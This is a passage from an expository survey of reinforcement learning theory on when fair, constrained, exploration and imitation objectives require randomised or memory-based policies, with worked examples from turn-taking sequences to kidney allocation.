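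The same idea works for larger discount factors. Suppose the first recipient must still receive a total value of R, in units of the current reward, where R is at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of all the rewards from now on. If R is at least 1, the agent gives the current reward to the first recipient, and otherwise to the second. The next reward is worth γ times as much, so the amount the first recipient must still receive, in units of the next reward, is (R − 1)/γ in the first case and R/γ in the second.

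In the first case, the new debt is again at most 1/(1 − γ). In the second, it is below 1/γ, and 1/γ is at most 1/(1 − γ) exactly when γ is at least 0.5. The remaining rewards can therefore always cover the debt. Since the discounted value of those rewards shrinks to zero, the first recipient ends up with exactly the target.

When γ is below 0.5, the achievable returns have gaps. The first recipient's return is at least 1 if it gets the first reward and at most γ/(1 − γ) if it doesn't, so no sequence gives a return between these values. At γ = 0.4 the gap runs from 2/3 to 1, with the fair return of 5/6 in the middle. The second reward opens a gap in each of the two remaining pieces, the third in each of the four after that, and so on. After n steps, the pieces cover a fraction (2γ)ⁿ of the segment, which for γ = 0.4 is about 11% after ten steps. This fraction tends to zero as n grows, so deterministic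 sequences miss almost every point on the segment.

Mathematicians know this as a result about subsums, the sums of selected terms of a series. *Subsums of Null Sequences* (2020) states that the subsums of the powers of a number form a Cantor set, a set of scattered points that contains no interval, if the number is below 1/2, and fill an interval if it is 1/2 or more. *Multigeometric sequences and Cantorvals* (2013) gives Kakeya's more general result that the subsums of a series form a Cantor set if, from some point on, each term is larger than the sum of all later terms.

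The threshold of 0.5 applies only if the agent faces the choice repeatedly. In the earlier process with "stay" and "go", going is irreversible, so the shares that deterministic policies can give to "stay" have gaps at every discount factor. In the choice among A, B and C, the agent decides only once, so memory doesn't help.

### More recipients need more patience

Economists met the same problem in repeated games, where players may want an average of several payoff vectors that no single combination of actions gives them. A coin toss that everyone can see would provide it. In *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) restate Sorin's result that a deterministic sequence can also provide it. If there are m payoff vectors and the discount factor is above 1 − 1/m, then for any weighted average of the vectors, there is a sequence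 that gives exactly that average.

The algorithm assigns each of the m options a target share of the discounted time and always chooses the option furthest short of its target. Before step t, counting from 0, the shortfalls add up to γᵗ, so the largest is at least γᵗ/m. The step has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is at most γᵗ/m if γ ≥ 1 − 1/m. Under that condition, the chosen option never overshoots its target. Since the shortfalls stay non-negative and their sum goes to zero, every option gets exactly its share.

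For an equal split among m recipients with one option each, the threshold of 1 − 1/m on the discount factor γ cannot be lowered. The first reward alone makes up a share 1 − γ of the total, which is more than 1/m if γ is below the threshold. Three recipients need a discount factor of at least 2/3, and ten need at least 0.9.

When there are many options, m only needs to count the extreme points of the payoff set. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) states the bound this way and uses the result to sustain cooperation in games. By Carathéodory's theorem, the algorithm needs at most K + 1 of these points for K recipients, so a discount factor of 1 − 1/(K + 1) is always enough, and 1 − 1/K is enough on the Pareto front.

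Even this bound can be higher than necessary. Suppose the dispatcher from the earlier example chooses repeatedly among routes with rewards (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The dispatcher can then choose the reward on each criterion independently, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to reach the whole square, whereas counting the four corners gives a bound of 3/4 and Carathéodory's theorem gives 2/3.

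A sequence with the right total can still become very unfair along the way. At γ = 0.5, the recipient who gets the first reward receives nothing afterwards, and a player in that position in a repeated game would have no reason to keep cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore prove the stronger result that, for discount factors close to 1, some sequence gives the exact total and keeps the value of the remaining payoffs close to the target at every later date.

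### Whoever is behind goes next

*Greedy Galois Games* (Cooper and Dutle, 2011) uses a duel to present a simpler rule for an equal split. Alice and Bob are equally bad shots who each hit with probability p. A shot at step t matters only if all the earlier ones missed, which happens with probability qᵗ, where q = 1 − p, so q acts as a discount factor. Alice shoots first, and each later shot goes to the player whose chance of having won so far is lower.

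*The speed of convergence in the Cooper-Dutle dueling game* (Shallit, 2026) gives a short proof that this rule is fair in the long run if q is at least 0.5. After n shots, the difference between the players' discounted turns is at most qⁿ/(1 − q), the value of all remaining turns. This difference goes to zero as n grows, so each player wins with probability 1/2.

Cooper and Dutle prove that as q approaches 1, the order of turns approaches the Thue-Morse sequence, which begins ABBABAAB. Repeating everything so far with A and B swapped extends the sequence. By Shallit's formula, the greedy order at q = 0.9 matches this sequence for the first 20 turns and then differs. Following the Thue-Morse order for ever at q = 0.9 would also be nearly fair, with returns differing by only 0.003.

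The monitoring agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues uses a similar principle, with its multipliers as a memory of which region is behind.

### Average reward

Under the long-run average criterion, alternation gives exactly (1/2, 1/2), because it no longer matters who goes first. To give the first recipient a different share x of the rewards, the agent rewards that recipient whenever their number of turns would otherwise fall more than one turn behind x times the number of steps. If x is rational, a repeating cycle is enough. Fudenberg and Maskin use finite cycles of this kind in proving their stronger result.

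A counter can also replace the random choice in the sensor problem. With a budget of 0.6 transmissions per step, the best stationary policy transmitted with probability 2/3 in one state. The sensor could instead stay silent for one step after each of the first two deliveries in every three, and for two steps after the third. Three deliveries then take an average of 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps and six transmissions, or 0.6 transmissions per step, and the average error is still 1.5.

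### Equal expectations, different outcomes

So far, two policies have counted as equivalent if their expected returns are equal. But their realised returns, the totals recipients get in a single run, can differ greatly. At γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards sum to 10.

| Way of sharing | Expected returns | Returns in a single run | Expected smaller return in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery at the start | (5, 5) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 |
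| Coin at each step | (5, 5) | Mean 5, standard deviation 1.15 | About 4.1 |
| Alternation | (5.26, 4.74) | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.74 |
| Whoever is behind goes next | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 |

The standard deviation in the second row comes from independent coin tosses, so their variances add. The toss at step t contributes γ²ᵗ/4, for a total of 1/(4(1 − γ²)), or about 1.32. The square root of this is about 1.15.

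The first two rows have the same expected-return vector, so any objective that depends only on J gives them the same value. The lottery at the start always leaves one recipient with nothing, while under the coin at each step most runs end fairly close to an even split. Alternation has a slightly lower minimum expected return than either, but it guarantees both recipients at least 4.74 in every run. If a coin toss decides who goes first, alternation also has expected returns of (5, 5), and each run still gives one recipient 5.26 and the other 4.74.

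Flipping a coin at each step divides the rewards more evenly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The standard deviation of each recipient's discounted return is √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)) times its mean, which is 23% at γ = 0.9 and 7% at γ = 0.99. Under the average criterion, each recipient's share is 1/2 with probability 1. A single lottery at the start gives everything to one recipient, whatever the value of γ.

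### Using the state as a coin

An agent that decides only once cannot take turns, but it may not need to randomise if the state already contains something random. In the constrained problem with a left and a right state, the best policy stayed on the left with probability 0.75. Suppose the state also includes a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across runs, such as the fraction of a second at which the run began. The rule "go right if x is below 1/4" is deterministic and has the same expected returns as the randomised policy.

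The random feature can also affect the rewards. Suppose an agent sees x and decides whether to act. Acting is worth 1 to the first recipient and 2x to the second, so always acting has an expected return of 1 for both. Flipping a fair coin to decide at every x would halve both returns. Acting only when x is below 1/2 gives the first recipient 1/2 but the second only 1/4. Acting only when x is between 1/4 and 3/4 gives each of them 1/2 without a coin flip.

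Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that such a rule exists for any finite number of recipients. The theorem applies to measures, which assign a size to each set of states, and requires them to be atomless, meaning roughly that no single state has positive size. If each recipient has such a measure, each set of states has a vector of sizes, one per recipient, and these vectors form a convex, closed and bounded set. That set contains the vectors for the empty set and for the set of all states, so it also contains their midpoint. Some set of states is therefore worth exactly half of the total to every recipient.

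Around 1950, the statisticians Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz used Lyapunov's theorem to show that a deterministic rule can match the expected rewards of any randomised rule in a one-step problem with atomless distributions and finitely many actions.

*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) extends this to processes with many steps. An MDP is atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In an atomless MDP with discounting, bounded rewards and a fixed starting distribution, every achievable return vector is achieved by some deterministic stationary policy. In the terms of the earlier test for randomness, D equals P, so no objective based on expected returns requires a randomised policy.

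Their earlier work had proved this for deterministic policies whose rule may change from step to step. Stationary policies are harder because changing a rule also changes which states the process visits later. The proof first connects any two deterministic policies by a path along which the occupancy measure changes continuously, so the return vectors form a connected set. With one reward function this set is an interval, which is convex, and an induction extends the result to more reward functions. Lyapunov's theorem for ordinary spaces such as the real line then follows as the special case of a single decision with two actions.

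The theorem guarantees only that a suitable deterministic policy exists, and the policy may be complicated. But finding one is easy if a fresh, irrelevant number x arrives at every step. A planner can solve the linear program for the best randomised policy, then use x to choose the action wherever that policy would randomise. This avoids the NP-hard search for a deterministic policy in the finite model, because x makes many more deterministic policies available.

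Taking turns changes little for the people affected. Two similar customers of the earlier website may still get different results, and the spread of outcomes is the same as with a coin flip.

### Do fair objectives require memory?

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest that max-min objectives may require a non-stationary policy, one that depends on more than the current state. Their example is the process from the start of this case, with one action for each recipient. They argue that the best choice may depend on how much each recipient has already received.

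This is wrong for their objective, the minimum of the expected discounted returns. They define policies as stationary and allow randomisation, and choosing each action with probability 1/2 is optimal at every discount factor. The agent doesn't need to compensate for a run of random choices that favours one recipient, because runs favouring the other balance it out in expectation. More generally, the proof at the beginning showed that, with discounting, every policy has a stationary randomised match. Their theorem about scalar rewards doesn't depend on this example.

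Siddique and colleagues make a similar claim about Gini welfare. They write that some non-stationary policy has higher welfare than any stationary one, but their formula means only that its welfare is at least as high. For expected discounted returns, the best stationary and non-stationary policies always have equal welfare if stationary policies may randomise. Their proof assumes that a stationary policy maximises the welfare of future rewards alone, but a planner can choose a stationary policy to maximise the welfare of the whole return.

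In their example, an agent has already collected (10, 0) and must choose between (0, 10) and (5, 5) before the process ends. With Gini weights (0.8, 0.2), (5, 5) looks better on its own, with a welfare of 5 against 2. With the earlier rewards included, (0, 10) gives a total of (10, 10) and a welfare of 10, while (5, 5) gives (15, 5) and a welfare of 7. Memory would help if the agent couldn't otherwise know what it had collected, but here it always arrives with (10, 0), so a stationary policy that always picks (0, 10) gets the full welfare of 10.

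Memory becomes useful if we change the problem slightly, so that the agent arrives with (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with probability 1/2, and then chooses whether to add (10, 0) or (0, 10).

| Policy for the last choice | Expected returns | Gini welfare of expected returns | Average Gini welfare of realised returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add (0, 10) | (5, 15) | 7 | 7 |
| Toss a fair coin | (10, 10) | 10 | 7 |
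| Pay whoever has nothing | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |

Memory and the coin are equally good for expected returns, and both are better than a fixed choice. Only memory gives (10, 10) in every run. Half of the runs with the coin end at (20, 0) or (0, 20), each with a welfare of 4.

So memory helps if the agent may not randomise or if the objective depends on realised returns. In the species conservation experiment of Siddique and colleagues, the deterministic version with memory had higher welfare than the deterministic version without it. This fits the idea that memory helps when the agent may not randomise, but it doesn't show that memory would beat a well-trained stationary policy that can randomise.

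The proof that stationary randomised policies suffice assumes a common discount factor, so different discount factors create another exception. Suppose the first recipient discounts at 0.5 and the second at 0.9. Choosing the first recipient once and the second at every later step gives returns of (1, 9). A stationary policy that gives the first recipient the same return must choose that recipient half the time, which leaves the second with only 5. Taking turns is better than randomising here, even in expectation, because the impatient recipient cares most about early rewards and the patient one can wait.

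Two papers study how to divide time slots fairly among patient people without randomising. *Fairly taking turns* (Mackenzie and Komornik, 2023) constructs perfectly equitable and efficient divisions for people with identical preferences. When preferences differ, it gives divisions for two people in which neither prefers the other's slots, and divisions for three in which each gets at least a third of the total by their own valuation. *Patience ensures fairness* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2023) allows different levels of patience and any number of people. It gives one threshold of patience above which everyone can get a proportional share, and another above which, if people never prefer a later slot to an earlier one, the slots can be divided so that nobody envies anyone else.

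## Visiting every state and copying an expert

The objectives in the earlier cases depended on a short list of returns, but other goals depend on how a policy divides its time among the states. An agent that explores an unfamiliar building should visit every room, and an agent that learns to drive from recordings should meet the same situations as the recorded driver, in the same proportions. Researchers usually express such goals as concave functions of the occupancy measure. Maximising such a function is called concave-utility reinforcement learning, and minimising a convex cost is called convex reinforcement learning.

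The usual function for exploration is the entropy introduced earlier, taken over states instead of state-action pairs. It equals −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s.

Suppose an agent starts in a middle state, goes left or right at the first step, and stays on that side forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first step has weight 1/2 and all later steps together have the other 1/2.

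| Policy | Shares of middle, left and right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 |
| Left with probability 0.7 | (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) | 0.999 |
| Left with probability 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.040 |

Choosing each action with equal probability gives one and a half times the entropy of either deterministic policy. Adding memory to a deterministic policy doesn't increase its entropy, because the agent decides only once.

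### Why the optimum can lie inside the polytope

When an objective increases in each of K returns, its optimum is on the Pareto front, which limits how much randomness it needs. That limit is much weaker here. We can treat each state's share as a return, but the shares always add up to 1, so raising one state's share means lowering another's. Every achievable state distribution is therefore on the Pareto front. A mixture of at most K policies is still enough, but K is now the number of states.

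The optimum can be a point that lies on no face of the polytope other than the whole polytope. In the example, the achievable state distributions form a segment whose only smaller faces are its two ends, and the best point is the midpoint.

The same thing happens in any finite process if the objective is the entropy over state-action pairs. Each smaller face of the occupancy polytope consists of points where certain shares are zero. If the optimum gave no time to a pair that the agent could reach, moving a small amount ε of time there would add about ε log(1/ε) to the entropy, while the loss elsewhere would be at most proportional to ε. For small enough ε the gain is larger, so the optimum must give every reachable pair a positive share. A stationary policy therefore has to randomise in every state where it has a choice. In a process with 20 states and three actions in each, that could be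 all 20 states, whereas with a single constraint it was enough to randomise in one.

Maximising the entropy of the state distribution does not always require a randomised policy. Suppose three states form a ring and the agent can either stay or move to the next state. If it always moves, it spends a third of its time in each state in the long run, so this deterministic policy achieves the highest possible entropy.

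### Building a mixture one policy at a time

Entropy is a concave function of the state distribution, but not of the action probabilities. Adjusting the action probabilities directly until the entropy stops rising can therefore be difficult. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a six-state process.

For example, suppose an agent moves from a start to a left or right state, and then to one of three end states. The left state leads to the left and middle ends, and the right state leads to the middle and right ends. Policy 1 goes left with probability 2/3. From the left state it chooses evenly between the two ends, and from the right state it always goes to the right end. Policy 2 is its mirror image. Both policies reach each end with probability 1/3. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives the ends probabilities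 of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which have lower entropy. Choosing one of the two policies at random at the start and following it throughout would have kept all three at 1/3. Belomestny and colleagues use the term "hidden convexity" for problems like this, which are non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure.

Hazan and colleagues therefore build a mixture policy. They use the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956 that replaces a curved objective with a series of linear ones:

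1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at d, and use it as a reward function. For entropy, the reward in state s is −log d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states pay more.
3. Find a policy that maximises this reward. This is an ordinary MDP, so a deterministic policy is enough.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply all the old weights by 1 − η.

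The reward for a state that the mixture never visits would be infinite, so the method adds a small constant σ to d(s) inside the logarithm of the entropy. In the left-right example, let σ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, and start with "always left". The reward is then −0.31 on the left and 4.61 on the right, so the method adds "always right" for seven rounds, which reduces the weight on "always left" to 0.9⁷, or 0.478. The reward is then higher on the left, and the method adds "always left" again. From then on, the weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and the entropy stays above 1.037.

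None of the rewards along the way has the even choice as its only optimum. When the mixture is exactly even, both sides give the same reward, 0.386, and every policy is optimal. A Lagrange multiplier created the same tie in the constrained problem. The solution is therefore given by the mixture's weights rather than by the final reward.

Hazan and colleagues prove that for any smooth concave objective, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth near zero, and correcting for that makes their bound depend on the number of states. For three states and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 560,000 rounds, while the example above, which uses a larger η, gets that close in three. The bound guarantees that the method will get within ε of the optimum, but it is a poor estimate of how long that takes on an easy problem.

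In the experiments, the agents controlled a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The entropy of the states they visited rose from round to round and ended above that of an agent acting at random. As the mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct places in the same time. Random action was the only baseline, so the results don't show how much a mixture gains over a single well-trained exploration policy.

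*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raises a different objection. Exploration is often meant to collect data that can later be used for any reward function, but an approximate entropy maximiser may neglect some states. In the paper's analysis, the method becomes reliable for this purpose if its error shrinks as the number of states S grows, but the amount of data needed then grows as S⁵.

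The idea also appears outside exploration. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), on assigning storage containers in warehouses, describes the same step for concave objectives. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm solves each linear problem, and the result is a distribution over policies.

### A game against a changing reward

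Zahavy and colleagues describe all these problems as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses a reward function, trying to make the first player's score low.

When the objective is entropy, the reward player chooses a state distribution e, and each state s gives a reward of −log e(s). The policy player's average reward is lowest when e equals the policy's actual state distribution d, and that lowest value is the entropy of d. Maximising entropy therefore means choosing the policy that does best against a reward player who can see it and respond.

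If the agent plays "always left", the opponent names (0.5, 0.5, 0) and holds the agent to 0.693. If the agent plays the even choice, the opponent's best reply is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which leaves the agent with 1.040. As in the constrained problem, other policies do as well as the even choice if the reward stays fixed by that reply, but they do worse if the opponent can respond to them.

The two players can learn by playing repeatedly. Zahavy and colleagues measure each player's average regret, which is how much better that player would have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. The objective value of the occupancy measure averaged over all rounds differs from the optimum by at most the sum of the two average regrets. With standard learning algorithms, this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. The Frank-Wolfe method is the special case in which the policy player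 always chooses the best policy for the current reward, and the reward player always uses the gradient at the average of the earlier policies' occupancy measures.

The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* refers to rewards that change from round to round, so it doesn't contradict the earlier lemma that some concave objectives have no equivalent reward function. The lemma is about fixed rewards that depend only on the state and action. "Equivalent" there means having exactly the same set of optimal policies, so a reward under which all policies tie doesn't count. With these changing rewards, any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as the policy player, as long as the result is the average of its policies.

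The policy player doesn't have to solve each MDP completely. According to Zahavy and colleagues, making one update per round reduces the number of samples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε². But both figures assume that the reward player is given the true occupancy measure. The researchers acknowledge that estimating it afresh each round would bring the total back to 1/ε³, and only conjecture that reusing old samples avoids this.

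We can also picture the solution as the behaviour of a crowd. In a mean-field game, there are so many agents that no single one affects the overall distribution, and each agent's reward depends on where the others are. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) builds on a theorem of Geist and colleagues that every concave-utility problem is equivalent to such a game. For exploration, agents get more reward in less crowded places. If more than half of them went left, an agent on the left would gain by switching, so at equilibrium equal numbers go each way. Each agent can follow a deterministic policy, as long as half the agents go left and half go right.

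Zahavy and colleagues also discuss an objective that points the other way. DIAYN is a method for learning several distinct behaviours, or skills, without any external reward. It favours skills that an observer can tell apart from the states they visit. This is a convex function of the skills' occupancy measures, and DIAYN maximises it, so by the earlier argument about convex objectives, deterministic skills are enough. In the example, two such skills are "always left" and "always right", and drawing one of them with a fair coin gives the mixture with the highest entropy. (In practice, DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, which changes the optimum.)

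### Copying an expert who varies

In apprenticeship learning, the agent has no reward function, only recordings of an expert. Suppose the expert in the left-right example goes left in 70% of runs. The expert's state distribution is then (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), and the agent tries to minimise the squared distance between its own state distribution and the expert's.

Always going left gives a squared distance of 0.045, always going right gives 0.245, and choosing each with equal probability gives 0.02. The distance is zero only when the agent goes left with probability 0.7. An agent that always copies the expert's most common action would end up further from the expert than one that tosses a fair coin.

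Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed two methods for this problem in 2004. Zahavy and colleagues explain that the first, the projection algorithm, is essentially the Frank-Wolfe method. In each round, the reward for a state is the expert's share minus the agent's share, which favours states the agent has visited less than the expert. If the agent starts with "always left", the rewards are 0 in the middle, −0.15 on the left and 0.15 on the right, so the best policy is "always right". The algorithm then finds the point between the old and new state distributions that is closest to the expert's. In this example, it matches the expert's distribution exactly after one round, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. All the rewards are then zero, so the final reward function contains no information about what to do.

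Larger problems usually need more than one round. The projection algorithm only adjusts the balance between the newest policy and the existing mixture. Abbeel and Ng's second method, the max-margin algorithm, instead recomputes the best weights for all the policies found so far. Zahavy and colleagues show that the max-margin algorithm is equivalent to a version of Frank-Wolfe with a faster guaranteed rate of convergence on polytopes, which fits the better performance Abbeel and Ng observed.

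Under any ordinary reward function, one of the two deterministic policies earns at least as much as the expert, but the agent doesn't know which one. If it chooses "always left" and the true reward is 1 for every step on the right, it earns nothing, while the expert earns a discounted average of 0.15 per step. Copying the expert's randomness avoids this risk, because a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert has the same expected return under every reward function.

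GAIL, a widely used imitation method, also fits this scheme. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's, and rewards the agent for states that the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. If the agent always goes left, the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.59 that a state on the left came from the agent, and zero for a state on the right. So the agent starts going right more often. Once the two distributions match, the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.5 for every state, and the reward is the same everywhere.

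Çelikok and colleagues consider the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to infer the goals behind someone's behaviour. Their example is a ship's captain who prefers port A to port B. The shortest route to A passes close to dangerous waters. The captain is tired and likely to make mistakes, and so heads for B by a route with more room for error. Çelikok and colleagues model this choice with a concave utility that subtracts a penalty for mental effort from the expected reward.

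Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal. This rules out the captain's true preferences, because under those alone the direct route to A would be the only optimum. Çelikok and colleagues therefore let the reward also depend on the occupancy measure, and look for rewards that make the behaviour an equilibrium of the mean-field game. This condition allows the right explanation but doesn't identify it, because a reward of zero everywhere also makes any behaviour an equilibrium.

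### What happens in a single run

In the left-right example, every run spends half of its discounted time in the middle and half on one side, so its entropy is 0.693 under every policy. The coin toss raises the entropy to 1.040 only for the distribution averaged over many runs.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, object that most work in the field optimises this average even though an agent may have only a few runs, or one. This makes no difference for a linear objective, but under a concave one the value of the average distribution is often higher than the expected value of a single run's distribution.

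The difference shrinks as runs accumulate. Suppose we pool the states from several independent runs and compute the entropy of the combined distribution.

| Runs pooled | Always left | Fair coin in each run (expected entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.866 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 1.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.693 | 1.040 |

Mutti and colleagues give an upper bound on how much an agent can lose if it has only n runs but uses the policy that is best for unlimited runs. The bound grows with the length of a run and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The actual loss may be smaller. The bound requires an objective whose slope is bounded, which excludes entropy unless one smooths it, as Hazan and colleagues do.

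To show that the loss can occur, they compared the two kinds of policy in very small processes, with 1,000 runs each. In a process with three states and runs of six steps, the policy for a single run visited all states equally often every time. The policy for unlimited runs randomised in all three states and sometimes covered them unevenly. In an imitation task with runs of 12 steps, the single-run policy always matched an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two-thirds in another, while the other policy often failed to match. They chose these processes to make the point simply, so the results don't show how large the loss is in typical applications.

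A second paper, *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022), explains where the advantage comes from. In its example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both, returning to the middle after the first. A stationary policy that explores evenly on average has to choose a room at random with equal probability each time it is in the middle, so it explores the same room twice in half of all runs. (The paper gives equal probability to exploring the left room twice, the right room twice, or each room once, but with two independent, equal choices the last outcome is twice as likely as either of the others.) An agent that remembers which room it has explored goes to the other one.

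The two policies score equally under the usual objective, just as memory and a coin toss were equally good for expected returns in the turn-taking case. In this example, the agent could use a clock instead of memory, going left at the first step and right halfway through. It needs to remember the actual history when chance affects where it ends up.

### A single run never requires chance

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that some deterministic policy with memory maximises the expected entropy of the states visited in a single run. They treat the whole history so far as the state, and give a reward only at the end, equal to the entropy of the completed run. This is an ordinary MDP with one reward function, so it has a deterministic optimum. The same proof works for any function of the realised state distribution. A nonlinear objective can therefore require randomness when it applies to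 the average over runs, but not when it applies to one run at a time and the policy has memory.

The first of the two papers analyses only the single run in detail, and suggests that similar conclusions should hold for any number of runs. Its conclusion about memory may carry over, but its conclusion about determinism doesn't if the agent starts each run afresh. With two runs of the left-right example, a deterministic policy goes the same way both times and has a pooled entropy of 0.693. Choosing by a fair coin gives an expected entropy of 0.866, the highest possible for an agent that starts each run afresh. If the agent could remember the first run during the second, it could go the other way and reach 1.040 without randomising.

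Much of the theory still uses the average. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends guarantees to processes with too many states to list in a table, but it evaluates utility at the occupancy measure of a mixture of policies. If a robot draws one policy from such a mixture and runs it once, the guarantees do not cover that run.

One reason to use the average is that it is much easier to optimise. Treating histories as states makes the problem enormous. Three states can form about 59,000 sequences of length ten and about 3.5 billion of length twenty. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard.

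Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) give a shorter proof for discounted processes in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*. They use the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. In their construction, the agent passes through one state for each number and decides whether to include it. The cost is the squared difference between the total and the target, corrected for discounting. A policy with zero expected cost exists only if some selection adds up to the target.

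For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 10, no selection adds up to the target, and the closest total is 11. Under the usual objective the problem is trivial, because the three numbers add up to 16 and including each with probability 10/16 gives an average total of exactly 10. Averaging removes the difficulty here, as it does for the Hamiltonian cycle in the constrained problem, but in this case no individual run totals 10.

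Santos and colleagues also show that, for a single run, a stationary policy can be worse than one whose rule changes over time, which can in turn be worse than one that uses the full history. The current state and a running total of the discounted time spent on each state-action pair give the agent all the information it needs from that history.

The algorithm plans during the run using Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. At every step it runs 4,000 simulations, chooses an action and starts again from the resulting state. Planning this way avoids working out what to do after histories that never occur. The experiments compared the algorithm with a random policy and with the policy that is optimal for unlimited runs, using ten runs per task. The table gives the average cost per run, where lower is better.

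| Task | Random | Best for unlimited runs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, frozen lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, car in a valley | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, frozen lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, car in a valley | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In all three exploration tasks, the policy for unlimited runs was only slightly better than acting at random, and tree search improved on that policy by more than the policy had improved on random action. In imitation, the policy for unlimited runs already achieved much of the possible gain, and tree search added nothing in the taxi task.

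Tree search optimises the single run and uses memory, while the policy for unlimited runs does neither, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of memory. Tree search also needs a simulator of the process, which an agent exploring an unknown environment doesn't have. The running total needs an entry for every state-action pair, which becomes impractical in large processes.

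## One good and two claimants: fairness in expectation or in the outcome

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, X and Y, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use this example to introduce the common judgement that the hospital should toss a coin. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised the underlying problem for any indivisible good to which two people have equal claims.

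Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to X produces the returns (1, 0). A coin toss produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), so each patient has an expected return of 1/2. The smaller expected return is 1/2 with the toss and 0 without it. But the smaller realised return is 0 either way, because one patient always goes without. Whether the toss is an improvement depends on which of these two quantities matters.

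### Averaging first or scoring first

Let G be the vector of realised returns in a single run, so that the expected-return vector J is E[G]. We can average the returns over all runs and then apply a welfare function f, which gives f(E[G]), or apply f to each run and then average the scores, which gives E[f(G)]. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR).

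E[f(G)] equals f(E[G]) when f is a weighted sum, and is never larger when f is concave. The two can also rank policies differently, as in the earlier choice among A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). The last row of the table adds a gamble in which the recipients win or lose together.

| Policy | Possible returns | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
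| Toss a coin between A and B | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between both and neither | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss between A and B scores higher than C under the first criterion but much lower under the second. The two coin tosses tie under f(E[G]) for any f, because each recipient has a 50% chance of receiving 10 in both. A planner who dislikes unequal results would prefer the shared gamble, while one who cares only about each person's prospects would be indifferent.

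In the kidney case, throwing the kidney away has an expected minimum of 0, the same as every way of using it. The function √G₁ + √G₂ avoids this problem because a transplant scores 1 and waste scores 0, but it still scores the coin toss the same as giving the kidney to X. Bradley and Stefánsson make the general point that no theory can favour the toss if it values each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the values.

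### Scoring each outcome never requires a coin

For a process with finitely many steps, let h be a history, meaning a complete list of the states and actions in one run. Then

E[f(G)] = Σ Pr(h) f(G(h)), with the sum over all histories.

Each f(G(h)) is a fixed number, so the expression is linear in the probabilities of the histories, even if f is curved.

Before the process starts, a randomised policy can draw the action it would take after each history it might encounter. Once it has made these draws, it acts deterministically. Its distribution over histories is therefore a weighted average of the distributions of deterministic policies, and by linearity its score is the same average of their scores. An average can't exceed its largest member, so some deterministic policy scores at least as high.

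The earlier result about the entropy of a single run is a special case. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) prove a version for processes that never end. If the expected score is finite under every policy, then for any policy there is a deterministic one whose expected score is at least as high.

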